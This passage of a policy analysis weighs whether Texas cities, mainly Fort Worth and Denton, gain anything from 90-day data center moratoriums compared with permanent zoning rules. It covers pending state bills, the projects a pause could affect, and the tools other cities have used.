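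Not all Republicans want to restrict local governments. Delegates to the party's June convention pressed for local control over data centers, an idea that appeared to have strong rural support (Schneider, 2026, *Texas Republicans press for local control over spread of AI data centers*).

Sen. Charles Perry, a Lubbock Republican, filed the most detailed data center bill, Senate Bill 338, in November. Its 15 joint authors include Brent Hagenbuch, a Denton Republican, and one Democrat, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). Perry and the joint authors make up 16 of the Senate's 31 members.

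| Proposal | Stage | Effect on city power |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal House Bill 2127 | Democrats plan to seek it in 2027 | Wider |
| Local control over data centers | Republican delegates pressed for it in June | Wider |
| Let the attorney general sue cities and seek penalties under House Bill 2127 | Some House Republicans suggested it by June | Narrower |
| Senate Bill 338 | Filed in November | Narrower on tax abatements, unclear on noise, distance and cooling |

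Senate Bill 338 would let the PUC set statewide standards for noise, light and distance from neighbors. A data center would have to comply to get a grid connection, certain state approvals or a local tax abatement. The bill would also limit abatements to 50% of a data center's market value. Edged wants a 50% abatement from Fort Worth, which is apparently the most the bill would allow.

It is unclear whether cities could set stricter standards than the state's. If so, Fort Worth could adopt the 350-foot distance whatever the PUC decided. If not, even the city's existing water policy might be at risk, because it accepts only closed-loop cooling. The bill would also accept other cooling methods that save as much water, or that use brackish water, seawater or wastewater from oil and gas wells.

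Kayla Landeros, who teaches land law at Baylor University, expected legislators to decide, based on constituents' reactions, whether to give counties more authority or take away cities' power to ban data centers. Either change would now need support from both parties. Senate Republicans can block a repeal of House Bill 2127, and House Democrats can block a bill to void San Marcos's ban. If both do, current law will still apply when Fort Worth writes its permanent rules.

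## Does a 90-day pause achieve anything that new rules would not?

Unlike new rules, a moratorium can stop applications while the rules are still being written. That is useful only if developers would otherwise apply in the meantime. Fort Worth may have no such interval, because its council could adopt permanent rules before it is able to adopt the pause. The case for a pause is stronger in Denton, where the new rules were still incomplete in December, but no developer was waiting to build there when the council began considering a moratorium.

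### What supporters wanted from a pause

Supporters in both cities described a pause as a way to get better rules. "Moratoriums are temporary, and regulations are permanent," Fort Worth council member Elizabeth Beck said in July, according to KERA News. She and the four colleagues who signed the July letter wanted time for research and thought a careful process would also give developers more certainty.

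Kaiba White warned the Austin City Council in August that without a moratorium, developers could get permits early and "get grandfathered in," according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council votes to regulate data centers*. The same risk exists in Fort Worth, where a developer with industrial land can build by right 50 feet from a house.

Denton's mayor, Chris Watts, valued the extra public hearings. Naomi Espinoza, a Fort Worth resident, told Courier Texas that moratoriums leave room for politics "from the bottom up." Others hoped for an effect beyond the city. Caleb Roberts of Downwinders at Risk wanted Fort Worth to "take a stand against big business," and State Rep. Vikki Goodwin thought a moratorium might send a signal to the governor and the Legislature.

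### What opponents feared

Suzi Rumohr and two colleagues on Denton's council argued that permanent rules could take effect sooner. Roberts supported the pause but worried that months of notice would lead developers to file early. McEachern told Fort Worth's council that a pause would not apply to projects with zoning applications on file. She also warned in her June slides that strict rules could push projects outside the city limits.

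Michael Crain, who later backed a short moratorium in Fort Worth, at first thought the city didn't need one. In June he predicted that a natural moratorium would occur because data centers need state approval before construction, according to CBS News' *Fort Worth residents push for moratorium on data center growth*. He was partly right, since Abbott paused new grid connections two months later. But the city has no say in when the state ends its pause.

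The warnings about investment came mostly from outside the two cities. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told The Texas Tribune that a local moratorium "discourages further investment," including from other advanced industries. He was responding to San Marcos's permanent ban, which gives a company much more reason to leave than a 90-day pause does. But San Antonio council member Misty Spears objected to a temporary pause, arguing that it would encourage employers to take jobs elsewhere while her city faced a budget deficit, according to the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

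Texas Policy Research's *Fort Worth Moves Toward Data Center Moratorium* argues on free-market grounds that governments should regulate impacts such as noise, water use and very large electrical loads, whatever industry causes them. It also argues that delays favor the largest technology companies, which can afford to hold land and pay lawyers while they wait. This second argument also applies to complicated permanent rules. A specific-use permit, for example, requires hearings for each project, which may cost a small developer as much as a 90-day wait.

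### Did Fort Worth need a pause to write its rules?

City staff were originally going to evaluate noise, water supplies and land use once the moratorium took effect, KERA News reported. The Fort Worth commission has already studied all three without a moratorium in force. It also reviewed about 1,500 resident surveys, according to The Dallas Focal's *Denton Joins Growing North Texas Pushback with 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The research Beck wanted therefore took place during the moratorium process, but the council could have ordered it without starting that process.

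The council may also be able to finish the rules before it can pass a moratorium. Staff presented their original draft on June 2 and planned for a council vote on August 11, 70 days later. At that pace, rules based on the commission's November 10 report could reach a vote on January 19, five weeks before the council can adopt a moratorium. The holidays or an argument over the 350-foot distance could easily delay the vote by those five weeks. Then a pause would keep new projects from filing under the old rules until the council finished the new ones.

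The council could also make the opposite mistake and put off stricter rules because a pause is coming. While it waits, developers can still file under the 50-foot minimum.

Infrastructure is a weaker reason for a short pause. In a survey by the North Central Texas Council of Governments, 96% of respondents said data centers could put the greatest strain on water resources, and 81% were concerned about the power grid, according to KERA News' *Tracking data centers* (2026). A city cannot build a reservoir or a transmission line in 90 days, but it can write rules on how much existing capacity a new customer may reserve, so addressing these concerns still requires rules.

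The extra hearings that come with a moratorium are a modest gain. A moratorium requires two, or three if it is extended. A specific-use permit requirement gives every project two hearings, one before the planning commission and one before the council, for as long as the rule lasts. Residents who mainly want a say over a particular data center would get more from the permit requirement.

The pause's value as a signal to the Legislature is harder to test, because state leaders were already turning against data centers before either council voted. Fort Worth's unanimous vote in August also sent most of any signal the city could send. Its adoption vote is scheduled for six weeks after the session opens, when legislators will already have bills before them.

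### Which Fort Worth projects could a pause stop?

Fort Worth counts seven data center projects in or around the city. One is under construction in District 7. Four more are proposed inside the city limits, one each in Districts 3, 6, 7 and 8, and two are proposed in the extraterritorial jurisdiction.

The moratorium would not stop the data center under construction. KERA News reported that a city attorney confirmed Black Mountain, in District 8, is also exempt. Edged has already had its District 3 site rezoned. The two projects outside the city limits are largely beyond the city's control. That leaves the proposals in Districts 6 and 7, whose developers have until February 22 to file zoning applications. It is unclear whether they have already filed.

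A pause would therefore affect at most two of the seven known projects, and possibly none. It would mainly affect projects that developers have not yet announced. Supporters could reply that a moratorium is meant for such projects, but many of the residents who filled the council chamber in August came because of Black Mountain and Edged.

### Did developers hurry to file?

The available counts show no rush of new projects. McEachern listed the same seven projects on June 2, KERA News counted seven in early September, and the City of Fort Worth still gave that number on its web page in November.

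This is fairly weak evidence, because the city may not have updated that part of the page. A developer could also be preparing an application that nobody has seen. Susan Alvarez, the environment and development director of the North Central Texas Council of Governments, told KERA News that developers do their planning and site work before they buy the land, and only then does the project "hit the government." A company that started work after the August vote might not file until the last weeks before the deadline.

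The city's August 11 requirement for proof of grid approval has probably discouraged early filing too, because the state has paused new approvals. Texas Policy Research called the combination one regulatory bottleneck on top of another. This helps deter a rush, but a developer can still file a rezoning application, which is enough to escape the moratorium. If Roberts is right, the zoning applications that arrive in January and February will show it.

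Denton's moratorium exempts the data center where Core Scientific plans a $110 million project, so construction can continue throughout the pause. The company registered the project with the state on August 19, the day after the council started the moratorium process, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). It plans to turn about 27,700 square feet of an existing building into a data hall. Because of the exemption, the company had little reason to hurry to file before the pause. It expects to finish on May 31, 2027, a day after the last date on which an extended moratorium could end.

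### Did projects or investment go elsewhere?

The two projects in Fort Worth's extraterritorial jurisdiction were proposed there by June 2, five weeks before council members called for a moratorium, so the moratorium did not push them out of the city. Nor did it push developers to rural Hood County, about an hour southwest of Fort Worth, where they had proposed eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres by early June, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Developers had plenty of reasons to build outside cities, including large tracts of land and the lack of county zoning, before Denton or Fort Worth considered a pause.

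A data center in Westlake, a town near Keller, is a better candidate for relocation, though Fort Worth's first hearing is unlikely to have sent it there. Westlake's council approved the 1.1 million-square-foot project 5-0 on November 12, two days after the hearing. But the vote followed months of legal fighting, according to The Dallas Focal's *Westlake Council Unanimously Backs 1.1 Million-Square-Foot Data Center Despite Keller Residents' Outcry* (2026), and KERA News had listed the project as planned in early September. The approval does show that a developer turned away by one city may find another nearby that is willing to approve a large project.

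A 90-day pause also gives a developer little reason to move. Moving means buying land, studying water and power again and possibly losing a place in the grid queue. Black Mountain needed 19 months to get from its first rezoning to an approved site plan, so a 90-day pause would have added a modest delay. Permanent rules are a stronger reason to go elsewhere. McEachern's warning about projects moving outside the city limits therefore applies more to a large required setback from homes than to the moratorium.

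In May, Fort Worth's staff wanted to exclude data centers from land near Interstate 20. The Star-Telegram reported that the land was outside the city limits and that its owners hoped the council would annex it. When a landowner needs the city's consent to annexation, the city has a chance to set conditions, with or without a moratorium.

There is little sign so far that either city has lost investment because of its vote. Edged withdrew its request for a 50% tax abatement, but KERA News linked that to the council's earlier decision to delay the vote, and the company still plans to build. Core Scientific's $110 million project is a poor test of Diorio's prediction because it is exempt. The companies that might be deterred have not announced any plans, so a decision to avoid Fort Worth would leave no public record.

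### What does the pause add in Denton?

Denton's utility had nothing in its queue in August. If that is still true, the moratorium isn't stopping any developers. Core Scientific was interested in more land in September, which makes an application more plausible, but it is unclear whether the company intended to file one this winter.

The pause is most useful for the city's electric utility, which has no process for reviewing data center requests, because it gives staff time to write one. One large contract could use up the remaining transmission capacity for years, and the city could not easily undo it. A short pause protects against that risk with little downside.

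Denton's experience also weakens the claim that new rules would arrive first. Staff had expected the amended code to take effect in October, but it was still incomplete in December. A pause helps protect a city against that kind of delay. The three August opponents were right that the city could act before a moratorium began, but too optimistic if they expected it to finish by then.

### Cities that used other tools

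| City | Tool | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lewisville | Specific-use permit for every data center | Adopted June 15 |
| Irving | Conditional-use permit | In force by August |
| Dallas | Separate land-use category for data centers | Five council members sought a vote in August; outcome unclear |
| Austin | Deadline for binding rules | Rules due by the end of December |
| San Antonio | New zoning rules, with a moratorium considered in parallel | Zoning vote planned for October 15; outcome unclear |
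| Denton | Moratorium and code amendments | Moratorium in force; closed-loop cooling required |
| Fort Worth | Moratorium process and a water policy | Closed-loop cooling required; moratorium not adopted |

Lewisville achieved the most in the least time. Its code had treated data centers as warehouses, which developers could build by right in industrial districts, according to the Cross Timbers Gazette's *Lewisville approves stricter regulations on data center applications* (2026). In May the city proposed requiring a permit for data centers, and the council approved the change in June. The council now considers a project's water, power, noise and compatibility with neighboring property, and can reject the project or attach conditions to it.

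The permit does not affect the city's two existing data centers, the older of which uses more than 40 million gallons of water a year. The city had received no inquiries when it adopted the rule, KERA News reported, so the council had not yet had to refuse a developer who was ready to invest.

Irving's conditional-use permit works in much the same way. Neither city needed a supermajority or a three-month procedure to gain lasting power to reject proposals.

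Five Dallas council members wanted a vote on a land-use category specific to data centers, according to Ruby (2026), in *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control*. The category is a modest first step, but a city needs it to treat data centers differently from other buildings. Fort Worth took that step in 2015 by adding a definition to its zoning ordinance, CBS News reported. It then adopted no standards to go with the definition for more than a decade.

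On August 27, Austin's city council unanimously ordered binding rules by the end of 2026 and said it wanted to ban larger data centers, FOX 7 Austin reported. That gave staff about four months, roughly as long as Denton took to adopt a moratorium. The order also requires staff to tell the council about any request for more than 20 MW of power or 85 million gallons of water a year. A project the size of QumulusAI's in Denton, at up to 20 MW, would not exceed the power threshold.

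Mayor Kirk Watson and several colleagues also recommended freezing approvals until the policy was complete. An informal freeze would be risky, because a developer could argue that it was a moratorium imposed without the notices, hearings and findings that state law requires. Austin's deadline puts the same pressure on staff to finish as a moratorium would, but it does not stop anyone from filing before the deadline.

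San Antonio considered rules and a pause together, as Denton did. Council member Ric Galvan and two colleagues asked for a moratorium until new policies were in place, according to the City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026). City staff recommended against it. The news site Deceleration reported that staff planned a council vote on zoning rules for October 15, while a moratorium could not begin before late December.

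The moratorium also lacked the votes. Deceleration counted four members in favor, four opposed and three undecided after the August 25 meeting. The council has 11 members, like Fort Worth's, so adoption would take nine votes. Even with all three undecided members, supporters would have been two votes short. Rebecca Viagran, one of the opponents, said a moratorium "would just be a patch."

San Antonio's draft rules also show why Beck worried about rushing. They would keep data centers at least 500 feet from homes, schools, hospitals, nursing homes and day care centers, according to the San Antonio Current. When asked about the distance, a staff member called it a middle ground between 100 and 1,000 feet. DeeDee Belmares of Public Citizen thought 500 feet was too short and wanted studies to support the distance, while Bill Kaufman, a lobbyist, wanted to remove the requirement. Fort Worth's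 slower process at least produced research briefs, although the city's summary doesn't explain the choice of 350 feet either.

A city may not need special rules if the developer needs a rezoning. In Prosper, north of Dallas, the planning and zoning commission voted 7-0 in September against a proposed $580 million data center that had drawn more than 400 written objections. The developer withdrew its application hours before the town council was due to discuss it, The Dallas Focal reported. That approach would not work on Fort Worth's industrial land, where only stricter rules or a moratorium can stop a project that meets current standards.

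### The cost of using the moratorium now

A city that adopts a moratorium cannot adopt a similar one for two years after it ends, so Denton would have to wait until at least March 2029. The effect of that wait depends on when developers apply. ERCOT has not yet allocated power to the large projects in Batch Zero, and developers who receive an allocation may apply for building permits only after both cities' pauses have ended. Denton could then face more applications in 2028 than it did in the winter of 2026 and be unable to adopt a second pause.

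Good permanent rules would make this much less of a problem. If Denton requires a specific-use permit for every data center, as its staff proposed in August, it will have little need for another moratorium. Fort Worth may have more need for one, because the commission did not recommend such a permit. A developer who meets the new standards could still build by right on industrial land, and the council would have no quick way to respond if the standards turned out to be too weak.

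Fort Worth can still avoid the two-year wait, which applies only if the council adopts the moratorium. The council could hold the first reading on January 12, pass the permanent rules, and postpone the final reading. It could then adopt the moratorium later if applications surged. The longer it waited, though, the more easily a developer could argue that the city's reasons for a moratorium were out of date.
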